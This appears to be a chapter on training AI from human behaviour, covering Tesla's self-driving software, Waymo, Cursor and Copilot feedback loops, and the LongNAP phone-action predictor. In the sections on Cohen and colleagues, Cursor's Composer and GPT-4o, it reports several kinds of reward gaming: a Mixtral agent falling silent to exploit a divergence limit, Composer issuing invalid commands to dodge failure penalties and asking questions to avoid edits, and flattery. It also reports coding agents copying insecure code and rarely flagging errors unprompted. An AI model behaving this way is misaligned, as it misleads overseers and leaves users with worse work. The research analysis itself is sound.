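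*RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) showed that this guarantee is weaker than it looks. The limit keeps the agent close to a *model* of people, whose predictions are guesses in situations it has no data on. A good model doesn't give an action zero probability merely because nobody has taken it yet, and reinforcement learning can exploit the probability that remains.

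Their proof uses an idealised predictor that considers every possible computer program as an explanation of the data and gives shorter programs more weight. Suppose one program correctly predicts everything the office worker does. A second program is identical except for an added instruction to do whatever earns the most reward from 1 January 2030. Both fit all her recordings from before 2030 equally well, so no amount of such data can favour one over the other. The second program is only at a disadvantage because it is longer, and each extra bit halves its weight. If the instruction takes $\Delta$ bits, the predictor gives this kind of behaviour a probability of at least about

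$$2^{-\Delta}$$

If $\Delta$ were 20, that would be about one in a million, but an agent that switched to maximising reward in 2030 would add only about 14 ($20 \times \log 2$) to the divergence in total, however long it continued. The same argument works for any new event that is short to describe, provided the reward is also simple. More recordings help only by leaving fewer simple events that have never happened, and Cohen and colleagues prove that this improvement is extremely slow.

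No one can run the idealised predictor, so they also tested a real language model, Mixtral. The agent played a teacher talking to a student, and unmodified Mixtral generated the student's replies. The agent received more reward when the student's replies sounded more positive. Over the conversation, it could diverge from Mixtral by a total of at most 10 or 20.

The agent learned to say nothing, because the student tends to be silent when the teacher is, and an empty reply counts as neutral, which earns half the maximum reward. The first few silences used up most of the agent's allowance. Later ones used almost none, because Mixtral also predicted that a conversation that had gone quiet would stay quiet. When another language model compared conversations, it chose unmodified Mixtral over the agent with the allowance of 20 in 88.7% of cases.

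With an allowance of 10, the agent can always do something that Mixtral would do once in about 22,000 conversations. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one in 22,000 real teachers would keep answering a student with silence. If they are right, the agent stayed close to Mixtral's imitation of teachers but moved much further from how real teachers behave.

This is good evidence against relying on closeness to an imitative policy to control a capable agent trained on a flawed reward, but not against imitation on its own. Sampling directly from Mixtral rarely produces a silent teacher, because sampling doesn't search for behaviour that earns a high reward. A designer who stops at imitation keeps much of the predictability but gets a weaker agent, one that plays like Maia rather than Leela.

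Cohen and colleagues propose a more cautious imitator for the agent to stay close to. It considers several plausible models of the person and gives each action the lowest probability that any of them gives it. Suppose three models of the office worker disagree about what she would do with an old project folder:

| Action | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 | Cautious imitator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Archive the folder | 50% | 40% | 30% | 30% |
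| Delete the folder | 20% | 10% | 0% | 0% |
| Leave it alone | 30% | 50% | 70% | 30% |

One plausible model gives zero probability to her deleting it, so the agent may not delete it either. The cautious imitator's probabilities add up to only 60%, and in the remaining 40% of cases it asks for help. As long as one of the plausible models describes her behaviour correctly, an agent that stays close to this imitator stays at least as close to her.

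In theory, the imitator needs help less often as it learns. But nobody has found a practical way to build it for a large language model, and Cohen and colleagues accept that it could limit how far an agent surpasses people. It might well have blocked the new corner sequences that AlphaGo Zero discovered, since no professional had ever played them.

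## Tesla's driving software, learned from customers' driving

US traffic law requires cars to stop completely at a stop sign, but many drivers slow to walking pace, look both ways and roll on. A policy trained to imitate drivers will learn to do the same, because most of them make this error.

In 2020, Tesla's engineers wrote a function that made its cars roll through stop signs. By 2023, the company was training a network on video of its customers' driving, and the network learned to roll through stop signs from customers who did so.

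### The rolling stop that Tesla programmed

In October 2020 Tesla sent an update to customers who were testing Full Self-Driving (FSD), software that steers, accelerates and brakes while the driver supervises. The update included a function called "rolling stop", which let the car pass a stop sign without stopping completely. Tesla's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 22V-037* (2022), filed with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US regulator of vehicle safety, lists seven conditions for the function. The driver had to have enabled it, and the car had to be approaching an all-way stop, where every road has a stop sign, at less than 5.6 mph. The car also needed a clear view, with no relevant moving cars, pedestrians or cyclists nearby, and a speed limit of 30 mph or less on every road. If any condition was not met, the car stopped completely.

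This was a written rule, and a more careful one than many drivers follow. The recall report doesn't mention training on human driving.

Tesla met NHTSA on 10 and 19 January 2022, and on 20 January it decided to recall 53,822 cars, which meant disabling the function with a software update. It called the decision voluntary, though the timing suggests the regulator had some influence. Tesla knew of no crashes or injuries, and its chief executive, Elon Musk, wrote that "there were no safety issues", according to Insurance Journal (2022). But drivers who enabled the function wanted something the law forbids.

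A larger recall in February 2023 covered 362,758 cars. Fortune (2023) reported that the problems again included incomplete stops, as well as driving straight on from turn-only lanes. Tesla's software still relied on hundreds of thousands of lines of handwritten code at the time, so this recall is also weak evidence about imitation.

### The network trained on customers' video

Version 12 of FSD, which Musk demonstrated in a livestream in August 2023, replaced nearly all of the handwritten driving rules with a network trained on video from customers' cars. Musk said no line of code told the car to stop at a stop sign (Kothari, 2023, *Key Takeaways From Tesla CEO Elon Musk's FSD V12 Test Drive*). At one intersection, the car slowed down, rolled over the painted line and kept going. Ashok Elluswamy, who led the software team, said only 0.5% of people actually stop. Musk added that Tesla had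 artificially trained the system to obey stop signs because regulators insisted.

Notebookcheck's *Elon Musk takes FSD Beta V12 on 45-minute rush hour demo* gives the 0.5% figure as the share of drivers who stop completely at *all* stop signs, and reports that Musk first said 5% before Elluswamy corrected him. That share can be much lower than the share of stops that are complete. If every driver stopped fully at 19 signs out of 20, 95% of the stops in the log would be complete, but almost no driver would stop fully at every sign over a year. Neither account explains how Tesla measured the figure.

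Walter Isaacson's 2023 biography of Musk describes the same network and explains how Tesla chose its data, in the passage *Cars that learn from humans*. Dhaval Shroff, an engineer on the project, told Isaacson that the team used data from human drivers only "when they handled a situation well". Human labellers graded the videos, and Musk told them to look for what "a five-star Uber driver would do". The passage gives no figure for complete stops.

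That standard selects for skilled, comfortable driving, which isn't always legal. Few passengers would deduct a star for rolling gently through an empty intersection without stopping. Shroff also showed Musk the network crossing lane lines to get around rubbish in the road, which most people would want a car to do even though it breaks a rule.

Musk told the team to maximise the number of miles between human interventions. On a test drive in April 2023 he intervened only a couple of times, tapping the accelerator when he thought the car was too cautious, such as at a four-way stop. A car that stops fully, as the law requires, could therefore score worse on this measure than one that rolls through.

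Regulators, too, may not have settled whether self-driving cars should be allowed to imitate habits such as creeping past stop signs. Teslarati's *Tesla FSD v12 shifts away from 'rules-based' approach*, citing Isaacson, mentions a US study of the question.

### Getting full stops from a log of rolling ones

Suppose a log contains 1,000 approaches to stop signs at empty intersections, and the drivers stop completely in 20 of them, or 2%. A cloned policy will then stop 2% of the time. If each complete stop counts $w$ times as much as a rolling one, the probability of a complete stop becomes

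$$p = \frac{20w}{20w + 980} = \frac{w}{w + 49}$$

| Weight on each complete stop | Probability that the policy stops |
|---|---|
| 1 | 2% |
| 10 | 17% |
| 49 | 50% |
| 441 | 90% |
| 4,851 | 99% |

The policy usually stops once the weight exceeds 49. If it always takes its most likely action, it stops every time at a weight of 50 and rolls every time at a weight of 48. If only 0.5% of the stops were complete, the threshold would be 199.

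A network that outputs a single speed could behave differently. If training minimises the squared error, the network learns the weighted average of the recorded speeds. Suppose the rolling drivers cross at 4 mph. With a weight of 49, the network crosses at 2 mph, a speed that none of the drivers chose and that is still illegal.

Large weights also make the policy depend on very few examples. With a weight of 49 on each complete stop, the 1,000 approaches carry about as much information as 78 equally weighted ones, by the usual formula for effective sample size. If a police car was parked at 12 of the 20 complete stops, the network may learn to stop for police cars.

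It is better to collect more complete stops, and Tesla could do so easily because it had almost two million cars on the road by 2023. If each car passed ten stop signs a day and 2% of the stops were complete, that would be about 400,000 complete stops daily. Tesla could delete every rolling stop and still have plenty of data. Musk described a similar remedy in the livestream, saying that Tesla gives the network more video of good drivers when it makes a bad decision (Tesla Oracle, 2023). He later wrote that only about one mile in 10,000 is useful for training, Teslarati reported. But people who always stop completely may be unusual in other ways. If many of them are nervous drivers, the network will also learn to hesitate at roundabouts.

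Designers can instead keep the log as it is and add a penalty $\lambda$ for rolling. Training then maximises

$$0.02\log p + 0.98\log(1-p) - \lambda(1-p)$$

A penalty of 1.92 makes the policy stop half the time, but making it stop 90% of the time takes a penalty of 9.8, and 99% takes about 98. The penalty has to grow this much because the logarithmic loss rises steeply as the policy becomes very unlikely to do what 98% of drivers did.

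The most reliable correction is a separate rule that holds the car at the line until its speed reaches zero. It works whatever the log contains, provided the car detects the sign. But it brings back some of the handwritten code that Tesla had removed, and it needs exceptions, such as when a police officer waves the car through. The 2022 recall was easy to carry out because the rolling stop was a separate function that Tesla could turn off. Tesla can't turn off a habit learned from video in the same way, so it would have to change the data, retrain the network and check that no other behaviour had become worse.

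### Learning from the brake light

Even if every driver in the log stops properly, a policy can learn to stop for the wrong reason. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) gives the example of a network whose input shows both the road and the dashboard, where a light comes on whenever the driver brakes. The network can predict most of the braking in the recordings from the light alone. But when the network is driving, the light comes on only after the network brakes, so a network that relies on the light doesn't brake for a pedestrian. An identical network with the dashboard covered drives well.

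More recordings may not help, because the light accompanies the braking in the new ones too. The network needs cases where the car brakes without the light coming on, such as when the light is broken. De Haan and colleagues tested this by showing policies their own previous action in several simple control tasks and video games. These policies either needed many more demonstrations to match policies without that information or never matched them. In Pong, the policy with the extra information predicted the expert's moves on new recordings better but played worse.

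They also cite an earlier experiment in the video game Grand Theft Auto V. A network that was given its car's recent positions predicted recorded driving better than one that wasn't. But when the two networks drove, the one given recent positions covered about half as much distance as the other and had more interventions (2.9 against 1.3) and more collisions (6.5 against 3.4).

To fix this, De Haan and colleagues train one network that can act on any subset of its inputs, then find out which subset works. One way is to ask an expert what to do in situations where the subsets lead to different actions. A driver who sees a lit brake light and an empty road would not brake, which rules out the light as the cause. The other way is to let the network drive with different subsets, preferably in a simulator, and compare the rewards. The first method needed far fewer questions than DAgger, but neither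 method can work from recorded driving alone.

The problem persists, and *Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation* (2026) describes a case in which part of a network can fit the training data exactly by copying one of its inputs, so no amount of data removes the shortcut. It also mentions the "inertia problem", in which a policy that receives the car's speed as an input learns that a stopped car stays stopped, so the car might stop at a stop sign and never start again. Some researchers attribute these failures to distribution shift instead of causal confusion.

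### What imitation alone could not do for Waymo

Waymo, the self-driving company owned by Google's parent, ran into both problems in 2018. In *ChauffeurNet*, Bansal, Krizhevsky and Ogale (2018) trained a network on about 60 days of human driving. The network took in a drawing of the scene from above, showing the road, signs, other vehicles and the car's own recent positions, and predicted the car's path over the next two seconds.

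The car's recent positions created the same kind of shortcut as the brake light. A network could learn to stop at a sign only when the car was already slowing down, so it would never begin to stop. Bansal and colleagues therefore hid these positions in half of the training examples. With that change, plain imitation handled stop signs and red lights well in simulation.

The imitating network did much worse in situations that the recorded drivers had rarely or never been in. It hit a car parked at the side of the road about half the time and sometimes got stuck behind it. When Bansal and colleagues started the network away from the centre of its lane before a bend, it recovered in none of the 20 scenarios.

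To fix this, they altered some of the recordings by moving the car up to half a metre, turning it, and drawing a smooth path back to its original route. Some of the altered paths left the road or hit other vehicles, and penalties taught the network to avoid doing either. For a random half of the examples, they trained the network on the penalties alone, ignoring what the driver had done. Compared with halving the weight on imitation in every example, this worked better around the parked car but worse behind a slow car.

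The final network recovered from every off-centre start and hit the parked car in only 10% of scenarios. In some of those, it started too fast to steer around the car in time. It was less accurate than plain imitation at predicting recorded driving, so that kind of accuracy is a poor guide to how well a policy drives. Bansal and colleagues also tested the network with and without stop signs in the drawing. It behaved correctly each time, which is good evidence that it was responding to the sign.

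The network later drove a real car, but it was not yet as good as conventional planning software. Bansal and colleagues suggested restricting its predicted paths to legal ones, such as those within the speed limit. That would combine a learned policy with a fixed rule, much like holding the car at the stop line.

### The federal investigations

NHTSA opened an investigation into traffic violations by FSD on 7 October 2025, covering about 2.88 million cars (*Traffic safety violations while Full Self Driving ("FSD") is engaged*, 2025). The investigation began with 58 reports, which included 14 crashes and 23 injuries (Reuters, 2025). By December the agency had 62 complaints, plus media reports and crash reports filed under a standing order. NHTSA's letter to Tesla, *Information Request ID PE25012-01* (2025), lists running red lights, entering opposing lanes, misusing turn lanes and violations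 at railway crossings, but not rolling stops.

Tesla asked for more time, and NHTSA (2026) extended the deadline for some answers to 23 February. In January, Tesla still had 8,313 records to check by hand for possible violations. The investigation was still open in March 2026, according to Electrek.

A separate complaint, a petition NHTSA received in September 2026, alleges that Tesla's driverless taxis speed through active school zones. The evidence consists of three social media videos and four incidents in NHTSA's count, with no crashes, as Lambert (2026) reports in *NHTSA weighs probe into claims Tesla Robotaxis speed in school zones*. The agency has until about 21 January 2027 to decide whether to investigate.

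In its letter, NHTSA asks Tesla what caused the violations but does not mention training on human driving. Most of the violations are probably not copied habits, because few people deliberately run red lights or drive on the wrong side of the road. Causal confusion could explain running a red light, if the network learned to set off when the cars beside it do instead of when its own light turns green, but the system could also have failed to see the light. Speeding near schools is more likely to be a copied habit, because many people do it, but a missed sign or a badly chosen speed setting would look the same on video.

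### Drivers' consent

According to The Robot Report, Tesla's cars keep detailed records of where they have been, and the company has a huge library of video from them. *Cars that learn from humans* describes how Tesla trained its network on customers' video, but does not mention what the company told those customers or whether they could refuse.

An owner who agreed to share video to improve the product might not expect a stranger to grade their driving. Owners also can't consent on behalf of other people the cameras record. A cyclist waiting at the same stop sign as the car may appear in the training data without having agreed to it.

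## Coding assistants that learn from what programmers accept and reject

When a driver takes over from Tesla's software, Tesla learns that the driver disliked something the car did. Programmers who use AI coding assistants give signals like this far more often. When the assistant suggests code, the programmer either presses Tab to insert it or ignores it and keeps typing. Researchers use the term "implicit feedback" for approval or disapproval inferred from behaviour. Cursor, a company that makes a code editor, uses this feedback as a reward, so its model learns from how programmers react to suggestions as well as from code that people have written.

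### A reward for pressing Tab

Cursor's suggestion model, Tab, predicts the programmer's next change to the code. It runs whenever the programmer types a character or moves the cursor, and in 2025 it handled more than 400 million requests a day. The next change is often impossible to predict, and wrong suggestions are distracting, so the model also has to learn when to show nothing.

Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, explain the method with a simplified reward. An accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one earns −0.25, and showing nothing earns 0. If the programmer would accept a suggestion with probability $p$, showing it earns on average

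$$0.75p - 0.25(1-p) = p - 0.25$$

This is positive only when $p$ is above 0.25, so a policy that maximises the reward makes a suggestion only if it is more than 25% likely to be accepted. The designers chose this threshold, which amounts to treating one useful suggestion as worth three useless interruptions. With rewards of 0.9 and −0.1, the threshold would be 10%.

GitHub Copilot, a rival of Cursor, used a separate filter to decide when to show a suggestion. In 2022 Parth Thakkar found that the filter was a small model that calculated a score from 11 features, such as the programming language and whether the programmer had accepted the previous suggestion. Copilot showed nothing if the score was below 15%. Cursor wanted the suggestion model itself to learn when to show nothing, because that model already has a detailed representation of the code.

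To raise the average reward $J$, Cursor changes the model's weights $\theta$ in the direction

$$\nabla_\theta J = \mathbb{E}\big[\,r\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a \mid o)\,\big]$$

Here $o$ is the state of the code, $a$ is what the model did, $r$ is the reward, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over many requests. The symbol $\nabla_\theta$ is the change in the weights that increases a quantity fastest. Accepted suggestions become more likely and rejected ones less likely, and lowering the probability of a rejected suggestion leaves more for showing nothing.

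The formula only holds if the suggestions come from the current version of the model. Cursor therefore has to release each new version to users and collect their reactions before adjusting the model again. In 2025 that took 1.5 to 2 hours, during which roughly 30 million requests came in. The model also has to act somewhat randomly, because Cursor can't tell whether a programmer would have accepted a suggestion that never appeared.

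The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions than its predecessor, with a 28% higher acceptance rate. Since 0.79 × 1.28 is about 1.01, users accepted almost as many suggestions as before, assuming the two models handled similar requests. If the old acceptance rate was 30%, rejections fell by about 30%. The gain was therefore mostly fewer interruptions, which is useful but doesn't show that the accepted code got better.

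### Accepted code and good code

The simplified reward favours easy suggestions. A closing bracket that programmers accept 95% of the time earns 0.70 on average, while a ten-line function that they accept half the time earns only 0.25, although it saves much more typing. Cursor's actual reward is more complicated and accounts for the suggestion's size. GitHub ran into the same problem when it optimised the original Copilot for the highest possible acceptance rate. GitHub's *The road to better completions* acknowledges that this could favour "a high volume of simple and short suggestions". GitHub now also measures how many accepted characters programmers keep.

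Programmers often don't keep the suggestions they accept. *How Do Developers Edit AI-Generated Code* (2026), a study of 53,600 edits, found that 21% of the first edits after an acceptance removed the suggested code. Developers tended to keep either nearly all of a suggestion or none of it. Most edits came soon after the acceptance, and their number dropped steeply after 15 minutes. A company could therefore correct many misleading rewards by waiting that long before scoring a suggestion.

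Counting Tab presses can also miss approval. *To Tab or Not to Tab* (2026) recorded 71 cases in which students typed out a suggestion themselves. In 53 cases, they then immediately modified it. The suggestion had evidently influenced what they wrote, but a reward based on the Tab key would count it as ignored.

*Control Models for In-IDE Code Completion* (2026) cites research showing that acceptance of suggestions correlates strongly with how productive programmers feel. But programmers can feel productive while accepting code they would reject if they understood it better.

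Suppose a programmer is writing the search box for an online shop. The assistant could insert the customer's text directly into a database command, or pass the text separately so that the database never treats it as a command. Both versions find the right products, but the direct version lets an attacker type a command into the search box and copy the customer records. If programmers accept the direct version 60% of the time because it looks simpler, and the safe version 50% of the time, Cursor's simplified reward averages 0.35 for the direct version and 0.25 for the safe one, so training favours the direct version.

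Programmers often fail to notice security flaws in AI-written code. *Beyond Passing Tests* (2026), a review of research on such code, describes a user study by Perry and colleagues in which participants with an AI assistant produced significantly less secure code than those without one, but were more likely to think it was secure. The review also describes BaxBench, a benchmark of web applications, on which attacks succeeded against around half of the programs that worked correctly.

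### Worse code after buggy code

Some of these flaws come from imitation. OpenAI tested this with Codex, a forerunner of the models behind Copilot. It had trained Codex to continue public code from GitHub. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021) describes how the researchers gave Codex 158 small programming problems. Before each problem they placed three solved examples, either all correct or all subtly wrong, with errors such as counting one item too many. They also tried giving no examples.

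Codex wrote worse code after buggy examples than after correct ones, and the gap was larger for larger models. Telling it to write correct code even if the earlier code contained bugs helped only a little.

This is what one would expect from a model that predicts what a programmer will write next. Suppose half of all programmers are careful and make a mistake in 10% of their functions, and the other half are careless and make one in 50%. With no other information, the chance of a mistake in the next function is 30%. After three buggy functions, the author is almost certainly careless, and the chance rises to about 50%. After three correct ones, it falls to about 16%. A larger model may be better at recognising a careless author, which would explain why the gap grew.

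OpenAI called this misalignment rather than incompetence, because the same model wrote better code after correct examples. The researchers doubted that confusion from the buggy examples mattered much, since GitHub contains plenty of poor code and they had chosen common kinds of bugs. Their definition of misalignment also required that the model can tell when the user wants correct code. They didn't test this directly but assumed that a little extra training would teach Codex to do so.

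Today's coding agents still write worse code when the surrounding code is bad, despite extensive further training that includes reinforcement learning. In *Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases* (2026), Sun, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues removed pieces of code from five real software projects at places where programmers had once made a dangerous memory error. An agent had to fill each gap from a short description. Each of the 20 tasks had two versions, which differed only in whether similar code elsewhere in the project was secure. The researchers then checked whether the finished program built and withstood an input known to trigger the original error.

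All five agents did worse when the similar code was insecure, by 25 to 49 percentage points, with an average of 35.4. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded in 91% of attempts with secure code nearby and 42% with insecure code. Telling the agents to follow the project's style widened the gap, while warning them about bugs or reminding them about security narrowed it. Even with a security reminder, GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded less often with insecure code nearby (68%) than with secure code (100%).

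The average gap exaggerates how much harm bad code does in ordinary work, because it also includes the benefit of good examples and because Sun and colleagues chose places where a known error was possible and similar code existed. In a separate test, agents wrote new web applications alongside existing ones that they didn't need to use. Compared with having no existing applications, insecure ones lowered the share of new applications that were correct and secure by only 3.4 points, and secure ones raised it by 4.4 points.

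When the researchers asked three of the agents to check their flawed code for bugs, they identified the error in 69.9% of cases on average. But the agents rarely mentioned errors without being asked. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 did so in 11.8% of its final messages about flawed code, and three of the five agents never did.

When asked to explain their flawed code, the agents said in 76.5% of cases that they had followed similar code elsewhere in the project. Such explanations aren't always accurate, but this one fits the experiment, where changing the similar code changed the result. Programmers usually want a colleague to follow the existing code, so the agents may do it not only because they learned to continue text but also because training rewarded it.

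A programmer who accepts the flawed code makes both problems worse. The acceptance can count as a reward, and the code becomes another bad example for the next agent that works on the project. An agent that reviewed its own changes before presenting them would probably catch many of the errors.

### Earning reward without helping

Cursor has since extended its method from single suggestions to Composer, an agent that edits files and runs commands at a user's request. In *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues describe how Cursor turned users' reactions into rewards and released an improved version as often as every five hours in 2026. Before each release, the company ran standard tests on the new version to make sure it hadn't become worse.

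Cursor compares versions of its agent by measuring whether the agent's edits remain in the code and whether the user sends a dissatisfied reply. Both measures are more informative than a key press. In one comparison, the share of edits that remained rose by 2.28% and dissatisfied replies fell by 3.13%. The new version also responded 10.3% faster, so some users may have been happier because they waited less.

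Composer also learned ways to increase its reward without helping users. Cursor had been discarding training examples in which Composer issued an invalid command to a tool, so Composer learned to issue invalid commands on tasks it was likely to fail, which avoided the penalty for failing. If success earns 1 and failure −1, attempting a task with a 30% chance of success earns −0.4 on average, so having the attempt discarded is better than trying to complete the task. Cursor fixed this by counting the invalid commands as failures.

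Composer also learned to avoid risky edits by asking the user a question, since it couldn't lose reward for code it hadn't written. Questions help when a request is ambiguous, but the reward never made it worthwhile to stop asking and start editing. Cursor changed the reward after noticing that the agent was making fewer and fewer edits.

Both problems resemble behavior that Cursor wanted from Tab, which should do nothing when a suggestion is unlikely to be accepted. That is sensible for a model that offers unrequested suggestions, but a user who has asked for a repair wants an attempt, or at least a clear statement that the agent can't do it.

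Jackson and colleagues argue that cheating is harder to get away with in live use than in a simulation, because real users are trying to get things done and will object. This is plausible for an agent that stops editing files, but much less so for the insecure search box, because the shop's programmer may be satisfied with the code and leave it in place for years. Measuring whether code remains would then reward the flaw more reliably than measuring acceptance did. To penalise it, Cursor would need another signal, such as an automatic security test.

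Longer tasks may improve the signal somewhat. Cursor expects users to return less often but to judge a complete result, which is easier to assess than a single edit. Users must still recognise a bad result, however. The Codex researchers warned in 2021 that a highly capable model trained on user approval might write harmful code that "looks good to the user even on careful inspection".

### Thumbs up for flattery

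Outside programming, OpenAI had already released a model that pleased users too much. On 24 and 25 April 2025, it updated GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, encouraged their anger and urged them to act impulsively. OpenAI began restoring the earlier version on 28 April.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. These ratings are explicit, unlike a programmer's Tab press, but both record an immediate reaction. OpenAI believes that the combination of this and other changes weakened its main reward, which had been limiting flattery.

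A made-up example shows how adding a useful signal can do this. Suppose a user asks about a weak business plan, and OpenAI's main reward favours a frank answer while users' ratings favour a flattering one:

| Answer | Main reward | User ratings | Total with weights of 80% and 20% | Total with weights of 50% and 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frank | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.74 | 0.65 |
| Flattering | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.58 | 0.70 |

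Neither score changes between the last two columns, but giving more weight to the ratings makes flattery the better strategy. OpenAI hasn't published its actual weights, and it describes the ratings as one likely contributor.

OpenAI tested the update on a small number of users before releasing it, and they seemed to like it. The test was unlikely to reveal the problem because it relied on thumbs-up ratings, users' preferences and usage patterns, which favour a flattering model for the same reason that the reward did. Some of OpenAI's expert testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI released the update anyway because users had responded well, and later called this "the wrong call".

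OpenAI's earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, says the company had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give more weight to long-term satisfaction. That should help with a bad business plan, since the user will eventually lose money and may then rate the advice differently. It is harder in practice, because the company has to connect a complaint made months later with the answer that caused it.

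### Training on Copilot users by default

In 2026 GitHub began recording users' reactions for training on a much larger scale. On 25 March it announced that from 24 April it would train AI models on interaction data from people with Copilot's Free, Pro and Pro+ plans unless they opted out. Brethof AI's *GitHub Copilot in VS Code review* also lists the Max plan.

The data can include what users ask Copilot, the suggestions they accept or modify, the code around their cursor, their comments, file names, how they move around a project, and their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. This behaviour log is detailed, but it covers only work with Copilot, not everything on the user's screen.

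Before the change, GitHub did not allow such training even if a user wanted it. Microsoft's *Manage GitHub Copilot policies, features, and extensions for individuals* describes the earlier setting as off and states that it "can't be enabled". Users can now opt out by setting "Allow GitHub to use my data for AI model training" to "Disabled" in their Copilot settings, according to GitHub's documentation. People who had already refused to let GitHub collect this data for product improvements stay opted out.

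In *Updates to our Privacy Statement and Terms of Service* (2026), GitHub promises to stop collecting a user's data for training after they opt out, but does not promise to remove what a model has already learned. GitHub may share the data with its owner, Microsoft, and other companies in its corporate group, all of which must respect the user's choice. It says it won't give the data to outside AI companies to train their own models.

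When a user works on code in a private repository with Copilot, the parts that Copilot processes can become training data. GitHub says that it doesn't train on private repositories "at rest", meaning code that is only stored there. A freelancer with a Pro plan could contribute a client's private code without the client knowing. GitHub excludes repositories owned by enterprises, but a small client's repository may not qualify.

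Customers of Copilot Business and Copilot Enterprise don't have to opt out, because GitHub's Data Protection Agreement with them prohibits training on their data without their authorisation. Their accounts therefore don't show the setting that individuals have to use to opt out. This difference may reflect bargaining power, since a large company can refuse to buy Copilot if its code might end up in a training set.

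GitHub told users about the change a month in advance and named the setting clearly, which is better than hiding it in a privacy policy. Still, as with the game clips on Medal, many people who leave the setting on may not know it exists. Tessl's *GitHub to use Copilot interaction data for training by default* reports that several commenters on the forum Hacker News thought training on people's code should require an explicit decision.

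GitHub justifies the change by arguing that real interactions make better models. It had already trained on data from Microsoft employees and seen "increased acceptance rates in multiple languages". That is evidence that the data helps Copilot make suggestions people accept, but GitHub gives no figures on whether the code was more secure or needed fewer repairs.

The default also affects whose habits the model learns. Programmers who worry about security are probably more likely to find the setting and turn it off, and excluding business customers removes much of the code that colleagues must review before anyone uses it. The remaining users may be less likely to notice insecure suggestions, and accepting them would teach Copilot to make more.

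## LongNAP, a model that predicts what a phone user will do next

Cursor's Tab model predicts a programmer's next change to a file. LongNAP, which a team led from Stanford University presented in March 2026, predicts the next things someone will do on a phone, such as checking email, looking at houses or filling in a survey. Shaikh, Teutschbein and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Next Action Predictors from Human-Computer Interaction*, hope such predictions will let an assistant help before the user asks. To do that well, the assistant would need to know both what the user is about to do and whether the user would want it done, and a record of phone use is much better evidence of the first.

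### A month of screenshots

The recordings come from the Human Screenome Project, which collected about 170 million screenshots from the phones of 257 adults. Shaikh and colleagues picked 20 people who had used their phones for at least an hour every day for a month. The sample runs from 16 March to 12 April 2021 and contains 1.9 million screenshots, covering 1,837 hours of screen time. Nobody had assigned these people tasks, so their recordings, unlike OpenCUA's, show ordinary use, including banking, shopping, games and private messages.

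The team's labelling software, NAPsack, removed near-identical screenshots and passed the rest to a vision-language model (a language model that also takes in images), which wrote a short caption for each action, such as "Clicked the 'Downloads' folder in the sidebar". This produced 359,219 captions, about one for every 18 seconds of screen time.

The phones did not log taps or typing, so the captions are inferences, like the labels that Standard Intelligence added to its screen videos. In a test on three ten-minute computer sessions, NAPsack's captions scored 0.70 out of 1 for similarity to corrected descriptions when it had keyboard and mouse input as well as images, and 0.60 when it had only images. LongNAP learned from captions made from images alone, so some of the actions it learned to predict probably never happened.

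### How LongNAP makes a prediction

LongNAP is based on Qwen-2.5-VL-7B, an open model with 7 billion parameters. It receives captions of the user's last 16 actions and the two latest screenshots. It then writes a short search query, and a keyword search retrieves up to five notes that LongNAP wrote about the same user when making earlier predictions. LongNAP uses these to write a new note on what the user is probably doing, and predicts the next eight actions.

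In the paper's main example, a researcher has just received reviews of a paper. The search finds notes that this person "procrastinates heavily on paper writing and figures", prefers the chat service Slack and divides work among coauthors. LongNAP predicts that the researcher will scroll through a dashboard of experiments, open Slack and message the coauthors about the remaining work. The search favours recent notes so strongly that a week-old note has to match the query about 33 times as well as a new one to rank equally.

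During training, LongNAP makes four attempts at predicting what the user will do next from each moment in the log. Google's Gemini 3.0 Flash scores each attempt from 0 to 1 for its similarity to the next eight captions of what the user did. Training then favours the attempts that scored above the group's average, as with Qwen-UI-Agent. LongNAP saves the note from the best attempt in its memory for later searches.

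LongNAP is trained with reinforcement learning, but the reward measures only how well its predictions match the user's behaviour, so the training can't correct a bad habit and can even exaggerate it. If a user dismisses seven update notices in ten, a model trained by behaviour cloning predicts a dismissal seven times in ten, but a model rewarded for matching the user gets the most reward by predicting a dismissal every time.

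### What a score of 0.38 means

Shaikh and colleagues trained a separate LongNAP for each of the 20 people on the first two weeks of that person's data and tested it on the fourth week. They compared it with untrained models, which they prompted with the user's recent actions, and with supervised finetuning, which here means behaviour cloning on the captions.

| Method | Average score |
|---|---|
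| Qwen, given recent actions | 0.18 |
| Qwen, also given relevant past actions | 0.20 |
| Qwen, after supervised finetuning | 0.21 |
| Gemini, given recent actions | 0.26 |
| Gemini, also given relevant past actions | 0.27 |
| LongNAP | 0.38 |

Gemini scores how well a prediction matches what the user did, so the score is not the share of actions that LongNAP got right. In one example, a user clicked on eight price pins on a map of homes. LongNAP had predicted that the user would scroll around the map, click on a pin, adjust the price filter and open a listing. Gemini gave the prediction 0.20, although it had identified the activity correctly. Another prediction scored 0.6 because the user examined a dashboard of experiments, as predicted, but clicked on different things there.

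Shaikh and colleagues count a prediction as well aligned if it scores 0.5 or more, meaning that the predicted and actual actions are mostly the same but may differ in details or order. LongNAP reached that level in 17.1% of its predictions. They measured the model's confidence by drawing 20 predictions for the same moment and checking how similar they were. Among the most confident predictions, 25.9% were well aligned.

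Gemini models wrote the captions, supplied the reward and graded the test, so LongNAP might have learned to produce whatever Gemini scores highly. This is less worrying because LongNAP won 79% of its comparisons when two of the authors judged pairs of predictions against what the user had done. Gemini with past actions won 58.5%, and supervised finetuning won 29.5%.

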